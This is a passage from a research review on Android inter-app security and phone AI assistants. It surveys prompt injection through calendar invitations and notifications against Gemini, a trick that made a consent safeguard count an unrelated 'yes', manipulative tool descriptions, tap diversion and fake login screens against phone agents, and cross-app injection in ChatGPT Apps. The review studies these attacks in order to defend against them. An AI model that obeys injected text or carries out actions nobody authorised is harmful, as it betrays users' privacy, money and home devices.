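These results are consistent with better tools leading to better enforcement, but they can't establish it, because activities and services differ in many other ways and Christan chose evaluations where gaps seemed likely. Because of that selection, the study also gives no overall failure rate. It covers one phone and only Google's and Android's own apps, and a single author judged what counted as a gap. Removing the other researcher's flaw and one duplicate, and counting the 18 schemes as one property, reduces the totals to 78 divergences in 101 evaluations. The manuscript does not yet state which gaps Christan reported to Google or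 which Google has fixed.

The most common mistakes resemble those from 2011. In 35 evaluations, an exported component did something sensitive without adequately checking the caller. In 13, text from the caller reached a database query without proper validation. Christan also found seven confused deputies, six cases of debugging or test components left in released apps, and five permissions so weak that any app could get them. Four apps had the same missing check because they used the same library.

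Christan also did a briefer review of all 376 Google and Android packages on the phone, which had 3,721 exported components, and found no other content providers without access controls. This is somewhat reassuring, but some of the vulnerable content providers that Deng and colleagues found had checks that could easily pass a quick review.

The 18 custom schemes carried sensitive data, including login codes, payment details and medical information. RFC 8252, an internet standard for logins in apps, warned in 2017 that other apps could intercept links that use custom schemes. It recommends PKCE, a method that makes a stolen login code useless to an app that did not start the login. Some of the apps may use PKCE or another safeguard, so Christan calls these schemes exposures rather than confirmed flaws. Christan suspects that developers know about the risk but avoid verified web links because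 those links take more work to set up.

### Protections that were switched off

Google built seven of the platform controls to improve security. On the test phone, three of these were disabled for all apps, and the other four applied only to apps that targeted Android 17.

Two of the disabled changes would have required the strict matching that Safer Intents offers as an option. The third would have checked certain database queries more strictly. Christan tested this on the phone and confirmed that a query it should have blocked still got through. Christan found no explanation in Android's source code for leaving the three disabled.

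The four restricted changes add checks on contact queries, hide some personal details in the contacts database, make it harder to tamper with data as it passes between apps, and detect automatic grants of file access. Many of Android's own apps target the newest version, so these changes may already protect them. According to an entry in Christan's appendix, no app on Google Play targeted Android 17, but the study did not survey the store.

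These seven changes show that a protection can be in Android's code without protecting the apps on a phone. Christan recorded only changes that were disabled or restricted, so the share of Google's protections that are active can't be estimated from them.

### Apps fixed after store warnings

Google can also get developers to fix their apps without changing Android. Its App Security Improvement program scans apps on Google Play, warns developers about known flaws and explains how to fix them. For some flaws, developers who miss a deadline for fixing them can't publish further updates.

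Google's ASI program had involved more than 90,000 developers, according to an early report, *Google's ASI program has helped secure 275,000 apps* (Technology Decisions). By February 2019, it had helped more than 300,000 developers fix more than a million apps, according to *Android Security Improvement update* (Mutchler and Kelly, 2019). In 2018 alone, more than 30,000 developers fixed over 75,000 apps.

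These numbers are far larger than anything else in the record, but they cover every kind of flaw that Google scans for, including outdated image libraries and weak encryption. Google's list of warning campaigns has 38 entries, of which four closely match flaws that researchers found in communication between apps:

| Flaw | Warnings began | Deadline for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Link schemes that another app could hijack | November 2018 | Yes |
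| Intent redirection | May 2019 | Yes |
| Implicit Intents meant for the app's own components | June 2021 | No |
| Implicit pending Intents | February 2022 | No |

Google does not say how many apps each campaign fixed. The total on the same page is still "over 1,000,000 apps", as it was in 2019, and the newest campaign listed is from February 2022. It is therefore unclear from these figures how many inter-app messaging flaws the program removed, or how well it has worked recently.

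The scans also miss flaws. Google had been warning developers about Intent redirection for about six years when Microsoft reported the EngageSDK flaw.

### Which kinds of change have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for fixes to individual flaws, because researchers can retry the same attack on a phone that has the fix. Examples include the fixes to the Settings app in Android 5.0 and to the original StrandHogg flaw by Android 11. Such fixes protect people once their phones receive the new version, but they don't prevent other developers from making similar mistakes.

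Protections that Android applies to every app should have the widest effect, since neither the victim's developer nor the attacker can avoid them by keeping an old target version. There is a little evidence that they constrain attackers. Christan had to run all the activity tests from an app already on the screen, because Android now restricts launches from the background. It is unknown how many real attacks this restriction has prevented.

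A rule that only makes developers declare something deserves less trust. Christan found missing checks on exported components in Google's and Android's own apps, years after Android 12 introduced its export requirement. Some of these components need to be exported, and their developers still had to decide who could use them.

Developers have rarely used optional protections. Few Android developers verified their links, and none of the iOS apps that Xing and colleagues scanned used the one check available to them. Both findings are old, and I found no adoption figures for Safer Intents or the new task protection. But developers now have much the same reasons to ignore optional protections as they had then.

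The sharpest measured drop in this research followed public disclosure, not a platform change. Meta stopped using its local connection method after researchers made it public, and the method nearly disappeared from popular websites within about two months. Disclosure worked because one company controlled nearly all the cases, so it is less promising for mistakes spread across thousands of developers.

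For those, the most useful lead is probably to check each request without relying on information the caller can choose. Two 2026 studies separately support this. Deng and colleagues found that checks failed when they relied on such information, and Christan found that enforcement worked where Android lets a component check each request. An app that offers functions to an assistant could use the same kind of check to confirm that the caller is really the assistant. This presumably would not stop instructions hidden in an email, because the assistant would still be the caller.

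## Can another app intercept what an assistant sends or sees?

Researchers have read the text that experimental phone agents were typing, altered the screenshots the agents relied on, and diverted the agents' taps to other apps. Researchers have also steered commercial language models toward the wrong tool, though not through AppFunctions or App Intents. No known study has shown an app intercepting what Siri AI or Gemini sends or sees on a phone.

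### Choosing a function by its description

An assistant that uses AppFunctions chooses among functions by their descriptions, much as Android matched implicit Intents to filters. According to Android Developers' Japanese-language overview, *AppFunctions の概要*, developers can also add guidance on how an agent should combine an app's functions. Android delivers the call to the chosen app by name, so to intercept it, a hostile app would have to influence which function the assistant chooses.

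Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much a tool's description can influence whether a model chooses it. They gave a model a request and two tools that did the same thing, then edited the description of one. They ran every test in both orders, because models favor whichever tool comes first. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

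Adding one sentence that described the tool as the most effective and urged the model to use it whenever possible made GPT-4.1 favor the edited tool. It correctly used that tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio of edited to original tool use to more than 11 to 1 for both models.

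Less pushy claims also worked on some models. GPT-4.1 used a tool about four times as often as an otherwise identical tool if its description said it was actively maintained, and 1.4 times as often if it said Google had developed it. Google's name had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. A hostile developer could make any of these claims, since the model sees only the text.

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested newer models on tools that web pages offer to agents. A hostile tool's description presented the tool as a routine step in the user's task. The attack succeeded in 72% of runs with Gemini and 35% with GPT-5.4, while Claude ignored the tool in all 40 of its runs. A result for one model is thus a poor guide to another. *ToolFlood* (2026) also notes that attackers often refine a description on a substitute model, and that it can work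 less well on the real target. The Gemini result matters most for Android, but the test covered web tools, not the assistant on a phone.

Even an honest description can draw requests away from a rival tool. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through MCP, the standard to which Google compares AppFunctions. They found repeated tool names on 73% of the servers, so models often need the rest of the description to tell tools apart. When several servers did the same job, one with a well-written description had a 72% chance of being selected, compared with 20% if the choice were random. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) cites earlier work in which models strongly preferred descriptions that closely matched the request. Manipulation may therefore be hard to distinguish from good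 documentation, just as Liu and colleagues couldn't tell from a manifest why an app had claimed another app's links.

Tool descriptions are also often wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%), and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. Among 400 tools that the researchers judged by hand, 96% of the mismatches the model reported were real.

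The most common mismatch, in 35.4% of cases, was a tool whose description overstated what it could do. One tool was described as asking the user before submitting an order to an exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. Another was described as converting a PDF on the user's own computer, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Shi and colleagues did not try to establish whether the mismatches were deliberate, and outdated documentation can also cause them. Bosu and colleagues found that intent filters could be wrong in the same way.

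None of these experiments used AppFunctions or App Intents. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026), the only known study that runs on AppFunctions, used a modified version of Android and an experimental messaging app. It examined where the content of a request came from, but not whether a description could mislead the agent.

Descriptions can probably mislead phone assistants as well, because the assistants rely on the same kind of text. This should be harder on a phone, since the user must have installed the hostile app and may name the app they want. Developers must also apply to join a preview program before they can publish functions to Gemini, which gives Google a chance to refuse them. But according to the August 2025 release notes from Android Developers, a developer can write one description for the language model and another for the user. A hostile app could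 therefore show the user a modest description and give the model a pushy one.

### The gap between looking and tapping

When an assistant operates a phone through its screen, the screen can change between the assistant's screenshot and its tap. If a call comes in just as the assistant is about to press "send", the tap may answer the call.

*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hostile app can cause such a change on purpose, in an attack called Action Rebinding. It begins when the user asks the agent to do something in the hostile app, such as write a note. While the agent is deciding to tap a harmless button there, the hostile app opens a different app that has a button in the same place. The agent's tap then lands on that button and might buy something. The hostile app needs no dangerous permissions, because Android lets the app on the screen open another one, and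 the agent does the tapping.

The researchers tested six popular open-source agents on a Pixel phone with Android 15. In the five they timed, the average delay between screenshot and tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Diverting a single tap worked every time. The researchers also tried 15 complete tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and deleting files. The attack succeeded on all 15 with two of the agents and on at least 10 with each of the others.

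Some of these tasks needed several diverted taps. This was possible because an agent that noticed it was in the wrong app often returned to the hostile app to finish the user's task, and the hostile app could then divert another tap. Three of the five agents tested for this always returned, and the other two returned in 45.7% of trials. Restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack more reliable, because the agent went back more directly.

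The agents were more careful when a dialog asked them to confirm file deletion, agreeing in only 1 of 60 trials. But when the hostile app first displayed a plausible reason for deleting the files, they agreed in 34 of 60 trials. Individual agents agreed in between 3 and 10 of their 10 trials.

In both Action Rebinding and task hijacking, a hostile app controls which screen is in front. Task hijacking replaces a real screen with a fake one to fool a person. In Action Rebinding, the screen that receives the tap is real. A person would probably notice that the app had changed, but the agent misses the change because it doesn't check the screen again before tapping.

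Recent Android protections would probably not stop this. The limits on opening screens from the background don't apply, because the hostile app is already on the screen. Android 17's optional protection against task hijacking keeps other companies' screens out of an app's task, but the hostile app only has to open the real app. Malware scanners are not much help either, since none of the 67 on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the researchers' app, whose code did little more than open other apps at the right moment.

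Qian and colleagues did not test a built-in assistant. Gemini also works from screenshots when it operates apps, so there is presumably a delay between each screenshot and the tap that follows. An attacker would need to get an app onto Google's list of supported apps or compromise one already on it. Android runs these apps on a virtual display, and it is unknown whether one of them could open an app there that the user had not approved. Gemini could remove most of the danger by checking immediately before each tap that the intended app is still in front, but it is unclear whether it does so.

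### Agents that run from a computer

An agent also needs a way to receive screenshots and enter text. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how five open-source agents do this: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five run on a computer and control the phone through Android's debugging tools, which the user has to switch on. The researchers tried seven attacks from an app on the phone, and every agent was vulnerable to at least six.

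| Weakness | Agents affected | What the hostile app needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends typed text in an open broadcast | 3 of 5 | No permission |
| The agent saves screenshots in shared storage | 4 of 5 | Access to shared storage |
| Accessibility services can read what the agent types | 5 of 5 | An accessibility service that the user has enabled |
| The agent types a password into a fake login screen | 5 of 5 | An accessibility service that the user has enabled |
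| The agent reads text too faint for people to see | 5 of 5 | Permission to draw over other apps |
| The agent reads text hidden by the screen's rounded corners | 5 of 5 | Permission to draw over other apps |
| The computer runs text from the screen as a command | 4 of 5 | Depends on how the text reaches the screen |

The broadcast flaw allows the same kind of theft that was described in 2011. Open-AutoGLM sends everything it types in a broadcast that any app can receive. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 do so only for characters that the debugging tools can't type, such as those in Chinese names. The researchers' app captured the private text in all 20 trials with each of the three agents. Zhang and colleagues recommend naming the recipient or requiring a signature permission, the same remedies as in 2011.

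The screenshot flaw involves shared storage, where Baidu's and Salmonads' libraries once saved the IMEI for other apps to read. Four of the agents briefly save each screenshot there before copying it to the computer. A hostile app could alter the image before it was copied, and the model then read the altered version in 19 or 20 of 20 trials. MobA avoids this by sending the image straight to the computer.

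The tests with faint text showed only that the models could read it, not that they would obey an instruction written there. All six models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, read it in at least 18 of 20 trials. In the fake login test, by contrast, every agent typed the user's password into the fake screen in all 20 trials. An agent that judges a screen by its appearance can be fooled in the same way as the people deceived by task hijacking.

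These results don't transfer directly to Siri AI or Gemini. Zhang and colleagues excluded assistants that come with the phone because those have privileged access to the system. The operating system can give such an assistant screenshots and enter its text privately, so it doesn't need open broadcasts or shared files. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* describes AppFunctions callers as trusted apps with system privileges, which should keep an ordinary app from posing as the assistant. The two hidden-text weaknesses and the fake-screen weakness are more likely to affect built-in assistants, since they come from trusting what is on the screen. That is an inference, and built-in assistants may have defenses that the agents studied lack.

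A built-in assistant can still have a badly protected channel. Deng and colleagues found such a flaw in a voice assistant, though it involved forged commands rather than interception.

The researchers reported the flaws in the open-source agents through public contacts because the projects had no private channel for security reports. Their paper does not mention any fixes.

### What the assistant may read

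Even without an attack, an assistant gathers private data from many apps. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri searched the user's messages, found a mention of coconut cookies and drafted an invitation with a menu for a group chat. If the cookies had come up in a private conversation, Siri could have revealed that detail to the whole group.

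Such errands require access to mail, photos, messages and calendars. Apple (2026) listed further powers, including buying things, opening files and acting in any app, in a statement about its dispute with the European Union over opening these features to rival assistants. It warned that attackers could hijack an assistant to steal passwords and photos. Apple has a commercial interest in stressing the danger of rival assistants, but the same concern applies to its own.

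Users have some control over Siri's access, but the settings are scattered:

- **Individual apps.** A switch called "Learn from this app" was on by default for every installed app in early 2025, according to heise online's *Siri learns from apps*. In March 2026, a user asked on Apple's forum for a way to turn it off everywhere at once, and the top reply knew of none (Andvari (2026), in *Do I have to turn off "Learn from this App*). It is unclear whether the switch stops Siri AI from reading an app's content when the user asks a question.
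- **Searches.** Siri and the phone's search function now share one interface, as Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, explains. Someone who only wants to find an app therefore also opens Siri.
- **Saved conversations.** Siri's conversations sync between devices through iCloud. Users can have them deleted after 30 days or a year instead of keeping them forever, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*.
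- **Company phones.** Employers can turn off individual AI features, but can't limit staff to those that run on the device, an Apple product manager says in *Apple Intelligence Management*.

The saved conversations can contain copies of data from other apps. Apple says that its servers do not keep users' data after processing a request and that outside researchers can inspect the system. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher quoted by Hindi, considers this openness a positive step. But Apple's promise covers the processing of requests, and a conversation the user has not deleted may still hold text from a message or an email. Android's permissions had a similar limit, since they did not protect the copies that apps made of private data.

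Gemini can already access pictures, calendars, notes and tasks on some phones, and Android asks the user before Gemini first operates an app through the screen. The EFF, a digital rights group, has published instructions for keeping Gemini and Siri out of secure chats. It found the companies' documentation poor and their safeguards weak, and could not fully determine what happens to the data.

No known study shows an app obtaining another app's private data through Siri AI or Gemini without the user's consent. But it could happen, because an assistant can copy text from an email into an app that has no access to email. The user wants this in the noodle recipe example, but data would leak if the assistant copied more than the user had asked for or chose the wrong app.

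Such leaks would be hard to find with the older methods. Bosu and colleagues could match the Intents that one app sent with those that another accepted. But when an assistant carries the data, neither app's code needs to refer to the other, and the transfer depends on what a model decides at the time. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists operation by agents among the developments that existing methods struggle to analyze. The absence of known leaks is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

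### Which failures are likely to recur

Misleading descriptions are the most likely of these problems to affect built-in assistants. Researchers have misled many models this way, and both AppFunctions and App Intents rely on what developers declare about their own apps. Action Rebinding is plausible but faces more obstacles, at least with Gemini. Open broadcasts and shared screenshots are the least likely, because a built-in assistant has better channels.

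| Point of contact | Shown in products | Shown in prototypes or tests | Inferred for Siri AI and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the recipient | Inaccurate descriptions in published MCP tools | Misleading descriptions that change which tool a model uses | A hostile app attracts requests meant for another app |
| Acting on the screen | Nothing known | Diverted taps in six open-source agents | Diverted taps, if a hostile app can get into the session |
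| The assistant's own channels | Forged commands to one manufacturer's voice assistant | Intercepted text and altered screenshots in open-source agents | Deception by fake screens or hidden text |
| Data from several apps | Broad access to private data | Nothing known | Data reaches an app that the user did not intend |

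## Can an app or a message without authority make the assistant act?

Both an app and a message without authority can make an assistant act. A voice assistant that comes with hundreds of millions of phones accepted instructions from any app, and in tests, text in a calendar invitation made Gemini open the windows in a user's home and start a video call. The first case is permission re-delegation much as Felt and colleagues described it in 2011, and a proper check of the caller would have prevented it. The second has a similar result, but that check wouldn't prevent it, because the invitation is only text that the assistant reads. The only caller that an app on the phone can check is the assistant.

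### A voice assistant that obeyed any app

The voice assistant's flaw is one of three cases that Deng and colleagues detail in their survey of preinstalled apps. They do not name the manufacturer. The assistant had a content provider that accepted instructions and passed them on, apparently so that linked devices and certain other apps could use it.

For each request, the content provider checked the stated origin and whether it supported the calling app. But a caller could supply the information used in both checks, so any app could pass them. The instruction then went to a highly privileged part of the assistant, which made no further checks.

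The researchers tested this on their own phone with an app that had no special permissions. They concluded that such an app could use all the assistant's critical functions, including sending personal messages, controlling smart-home devices and operating a car remotely. The manufacturer acknowledged the flaw, but the paper does not mention a fix.

HTC's messaging service had nearly the same flaw in 2011, but it let other apps use only its permission to send texts. An assistant that accepts general instructions from any app lets those apps use everything it can do.

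This flaw would exist even if the assistant understood every instruction perfectly, because the failure came before any AI interpreted the request. It is direct evidence that the old problem has recurred in an assistant, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is. The 20 vulnerable paths that the survey found in assistants and related features were in only five apps, and some exposed an assistant's inputs instead of accepting commands.

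What people say to an assistant can also leak through an app that plays no part in running the assistant. On another manufacturer's phones, Deng and colleagues could read full voice-assistant queries and precise locations from an app that collected usage data. That app also relied on a name the caller supplied.

### Someone else's locked phone

A person who picks up someone else's locked phone has no authority over it either. *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) describes a bug that let such a person use Gemini on Android 16 to send text and WhatsApp messages without entering the PIN. The bug worked even if the owner had turned off Gemini's access to text messages, according to *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (Gizchina, 2026). The bug could also restore Gemini's access to WhatsApp after the owner had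 removed it.

Google had known about the bug since May 2026, about ten weeks before it became public. Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) reported that in July a Google spokesperson promised a fix within the week and said the bug was not specific to Google's Pixel phones. It is unclear whether the fix arrived on time.

Privacy Guides also described a second bypass, which uses Gemini's Deep Research feature. The researcher who found it says that someone with brief access to a locked phone could switch Google accounts, change security settings and read the owner's conversations with Gemini. Google says it fixed this in 2024. The researcher says that the fix was incomplete and that the bypass still worked in 2026.

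These bugs require the attacker to hold the phone, so they threaten far fewer people than a flaw that any app or sender can use. They are also ordinary software errors. In the first, Android correctly asked for the PIN, but the code that enforced the request was faulty. Google can fix that code without changing how Gemini interprets language. The restored WhatsApp access is more troubling, because removing access is one of the few ways a user can limit an assistant.

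### Where Lisa's text enters

In Google's noodle recipe example, the assistant receives Lisa's text when the email app returns the matching messages. Its language model then uses the user's request and Lisa's text together to choose the next function call and its arguments. If Lisa has written a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. It might add an extra item to the shopping list or call another function available to the assistant.

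None of the usual checks would catch this. The email and shopping-list apps can each confirm that the assistant is calling, and Android can confirm that the assistant has permission to run functions in other apps. These results are correct, but none of the checks covers Lisa, who has no app on the phone and therefore no user ID or permissions to check. Deng and colleagues' advice to rely on the caller's real identity would have protected the voice assistant, but it doesn't help here.

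The comparison with permission re-delegation is therefore only partly right. The assistant does use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, but it does so for whoever wrote a text, not for another app. The user is also partly involved, since they started the task but didn't ask for the extra action.

Hardy's compiler is a closer match. Its user was allowed to name a file, just as Lisa is allowed to send an email, and neither had to break into anything.

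The change in who makes the request also changes who can attack. In 2011, an attacker had to get an app onto the phone, and an app store could refuse to carry it. Now an attacker only needs a way to send the user a message. A developer can close an exported component to other apps, but an inbox has to accept some messages from strangers to be of much use.

An attack through a language model is less certain to work than one through Android's old Settings app. The Settings app acted on the right message from any app, but a language model may not act on Lisa's sentence, depending on the wording, the model and the defenses around the model.

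*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) explains why the weakness is still hard to remove. When Android passes a message between apps, it checks the sender, the recipient and the permissions involved, then delivers the contents without interpreting them, so the contents can't change its decision. But an assistant has to read the contents to decide what to do with them, which lets the contents influence the decision.

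### Calendar invitations that gave Gemini orders

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts, in early 2025, when these products ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro.

The attacker needed the victim's email address but no special equipment. The researchers put an instruction in something anyone could send, such as the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email. When the user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as what was on the calendar that week, Gemini read the title and could treat it as an instruction. The user's settings determined whether a stranger's invitation reached the calendar, but invitations from people the user already knew would often get through anyway.

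Google had built in some protection. A central model gave jobs to separate agents for the calendar, home devices and other services, and one agent could not start another. But each agent returned its results, along with the attacker's text, to the central model, which could then start a different agent. To get around another safeguard, the researchers delayed some of the actions until the user's next harmless reply.

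The paper lists 14 attack scenarios. In the milder ones, Gemini read out abuse, recommended an investment or deleted an appointment. In others, it turned on a boiler, opened an apartment's windows, revealed the user's location or leaked emails. One scenario, which planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory, relied on an earlier demonstration by another researcher.

The scenario closest to the older mobile research used Zoom. Gemini opened the Zoom app and joined the attacker's meeting, and Zoom streamed video of the user. The attacker had no access to the camera, but the user had already given Zoom permission to use it, so the attacker's text worked through two deputies, first Gemini and then Zoom. Attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android because they relied on its permissions for launching apps.

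Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risks. They adapted their scoring system from a car security standard. It combines the harm an attack could do with how easy it would be to carry out, so the 73% is not a success rate. Nearly all the attacks received the same score for ease, so the ratings differ mainly because of the researchers' judgments of harm.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google called the attack techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of them working on the live product.

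The paper also predicts attacks it did not test. An assistant that processes incoming messages automatically, as Apple Intelligence does when it summarizes notifications, might read an instruction before the user has asked for anything. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a restaurant's name on Google Maps and wait for any user's assistant to look up nearby restaurants.

### Notifications after Google's fixes

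Google's new defenses stopped the earlier attacks, but within months a researcher at SafeBreach, a security company that had taken part in the first study, found new ones that used phone notifications. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes them. Gemini could read notifications aloud, so anyone who could send the user a message through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS or a similar app could get text into the model's input. An app already on the phone could presumably do the same by posting its own notification, although SafeBreach does not report testing that.

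At first, Gemini refused every attempt at a delayed instruction of the earlier kind. The researcher inferred that a safeguard was comparing Gemini's last question with the user's reply to check whether the user had agreed to the action. The new attack made Gemini ask for permission in a form the safeguard recognized but the user was unlikely to notice or understand. The user answered "yes" to a different, harmless question, and the safeguard counted this as consent.

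This restored much of what Google had blocked. Gemini again operated home devices and started a Zoom stream. Unlike in the first study, it also saved false information about the user to its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. The memory belonged to the user's Google account, so false information an attacker planted through a phone could affect Gemini on the user's other devices.

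The attacker could also make Gemini invent a message from one of the user's real contacts. This only required Gemini to speak, not to use a tool. A driver who has asked Gemini to read out new messages is unlikely to check the screen.

SafeBreach reported the flaws on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks described in the report. Google made the change on its own servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attacks on real victims, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

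Nassi and colleagues had estimated that, with a full set of defenses in place, an attacker would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. Google's defenses differed from that set, and SafeBreach's researcher got past them by trial and error. A classifier that recognizes the known attacks is an improvement, but Gemini still has to read strangers' messages aloud, so attackers can still get text into the model by sending a message.

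### Apps that share a conversation

An app can use the same weakness against another app. Wang, Jha and Lin studied ChatGPT Apps, a system that OpenAI opened to outside developers in late 2025 and that had 888 apps by May 2026. These apps run inside ChatGPT, not directly on a phone. A user can connect several to one conversation, and ChatGPT's model reads what all of them contribute but does not reliably track which app wrote what.

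The researchers built two apps, a hostile one that found tourist attractions and an honest one that booked hotels. The hostile app answered the user's question about Tokyo normally, but it also used an official function to add a message to the conversation. Later, when the user asked for a hotel, ChatGPT used the hotel app to search in Osaka. In a second version, the hostile app's message made ChatGPT use the hotel app immediately, without any request from the user.

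Both versions worked on all six models that Wang and colleagues tested in May 2026, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although GPT-5.2 Thinking required different wording. The researchers ran several conversations for each model but do not report how often the versions worked.

The hostile app could only write to the conversation and could not call the hotel app directly, but ChatGPT had the authority to use both apps. The hotel app received a valid request from ChatGPT and did nothing wrong, yet the user would probably blame it for the wrong city.

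The researchers also found two undocumented settings that gave an app's message higher priority and hid it from the user. They found no published app that used these settings, and the basic attack worked without them. OpenAI could easily remove the settings, but the official function would be harder to remove because 75 apps used it, often for ordinary tasks such as asking ChatGPT to summarize their results.

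Wang and colleagues reported the problem on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty program, which treated prompt injection as model behavior rather than a platform flaw. The function and its hidden settings were still available to every app in May.

How much of this applies to phones depends on how an app's text reaches the assistant. AppFunctions has no known equivalent of the function that adds messages to a conversation. Its nearest counterpart is the structured data an app returns after a call. Wang and colleagues tested that channel on GPT-5.5 Thinking, and none of the attack variants they tried worked. But an app's description of its own tools did influence the model, and AppFunctions also gives the assistant descriptions written by developers. This suggests that a hostile app on a phone might have more success with its description than with its results.

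### Access to a tool and permission for a particular call

An injected instruction does harm only if something carries it out. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines what happens after a model accepts such an instruction, and distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. A capability gate determines which tools an agent has, such as one that issues refunds. Authorization for each call determines whether a specific refund is allowed, given its amount and the account receiving it.

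Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three had capability gates, but by default none checked the values in a call against a fixed policy before running it. They could check that an account number had the right format, but not whether the money should go to that account. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's servers may make checks that the public code doesn't show.

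In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a request that a compromised model might make, to change the account that receives a merchant's payouts. LangChain carried it out in a simulated payment system, replacing the merchant's account with the attacker's. An added checker refused the same request because the new account was not on a merchant-approved list that the model could not change.

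Android's controls on assistants seem mostly to limit which capabilities an assistant can use. The AppFunctions permission and Google's list of apps for UI automation both do this, but neither establishes that the user wanted a particular message sent. An app could add its own check, but it may not have enough information to make a good one. A payment app can keep a list of approved accounts, but a shopping-list app can't tell from the word "butter" whether the user or Lisa wanted it.

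### How well better models resist

There is a reasonable objection to all this. A well-trained model might learn to treat Lisa's email as something to read and never as something to obey, in which case the missing caller would matter much less. The best recent models do resist far more often than cheaper ones. Mellafe Zuvic reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when the injected text presented it as a necessary part of the user's task:

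| Model or group | How often it attempted the action |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% |
| Average of 12 cheaper models | 60.3% |
| Average of 15 flagship models | 18.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, preview version | 0% |

These are attempts in a test environment that blocked any real harm, so they do not show how often an attack would succeed against a finished product. One person wrote all the test cases, each was a single exchange, and some of the flagship models also had high rates. Even so, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite is hard to dismiss, because two models from the same company and generation behaved in nearly opposite ways.

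The wording of the attack mattered almost as much as the model. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, never followed a crude injected instruction, but it attempted the action in 57.1% of cases when the text made the action seem part of the job. Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A test with only crude instructions would have made both models look safe. The 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger evidence because it was measured with the more persuasive wording, but it covers only the attacks in that test.

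A high refusal rate for one attack method may not carry over to another, and a real attacker can keep trying different ones. SafeBreach's researcher began with an attack that Gemini refused every time, worked out what was probably blocking it, and found another that succeeded. GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted instructions in data returned by an app but followed those that arrived through ChatGPT's message function.

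An attacker can also send more messages with little effort. If GLM-5.2's rate held outside the laboratory, about 87 of every 1,000 such messages it read would lead to an attempt. That would be a great improvement on GPT-4o mini, but a content provider that let through 87 of every 1,000 forged requests would be considered broken.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that no known technique can eliminate the risk, because any model that screens text for instructions has to read the text and may itself be misled. They are probably right that training can't offer a guarantee, but their argument doesn't rule out limiting what the model can do after it reads the text. Mellafe Zuvic's checker blocked all 29 unauthorized calls that an attacking model proposed over 40 rounds, without interpreting any of the text that had prompted them.

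For phones, the choice of model may matter as much as progress in the most advanced models. A company might use a smaller model for routine tasks such as reading email and notifications, to save money or to keep the work on the device. Its assistant could then lose much of the resistance measured in the flagship models. None of these rates comes from Siri AI or from Gemini operating a phone, and they may already be out of date.

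## Can the system limit an assistant by where a request came from?

An operating system can restrict what an assistant does after it reads a stranger's text, without having to recognize a malicious instruction. Several designs of this kind stopped every attack in their own tests. But many ordinary errands also depend on text that other people wrote, so a rule based only on the source blocks them too. Researchers faced the same problem in 2011 while designing defenses against apps that used other apps' permissions.

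### Keeping only the permissions both apps hold

Felt and colleagues proposed IPC Inspection alongside their study of permission re-delegation. (IPC stands for inter-process communication, which here means messages between apps.) It treats an app that has received a message as acting for the sender, and follows three rules:

1. An app starts with the permissions the user has granted it.
2. When the app receives a message, the system reduces its permissions to those that both it and the sender currently hold.
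3. The sender keeps all its permissions.

The second rule limits the receiving app, the deputy, to the permissions that it and the requester both hold. If P(D) is the deputy's set of permissions and P(R) is the requester's, the rule replaces P(D) with P(D) ∩ P(R).

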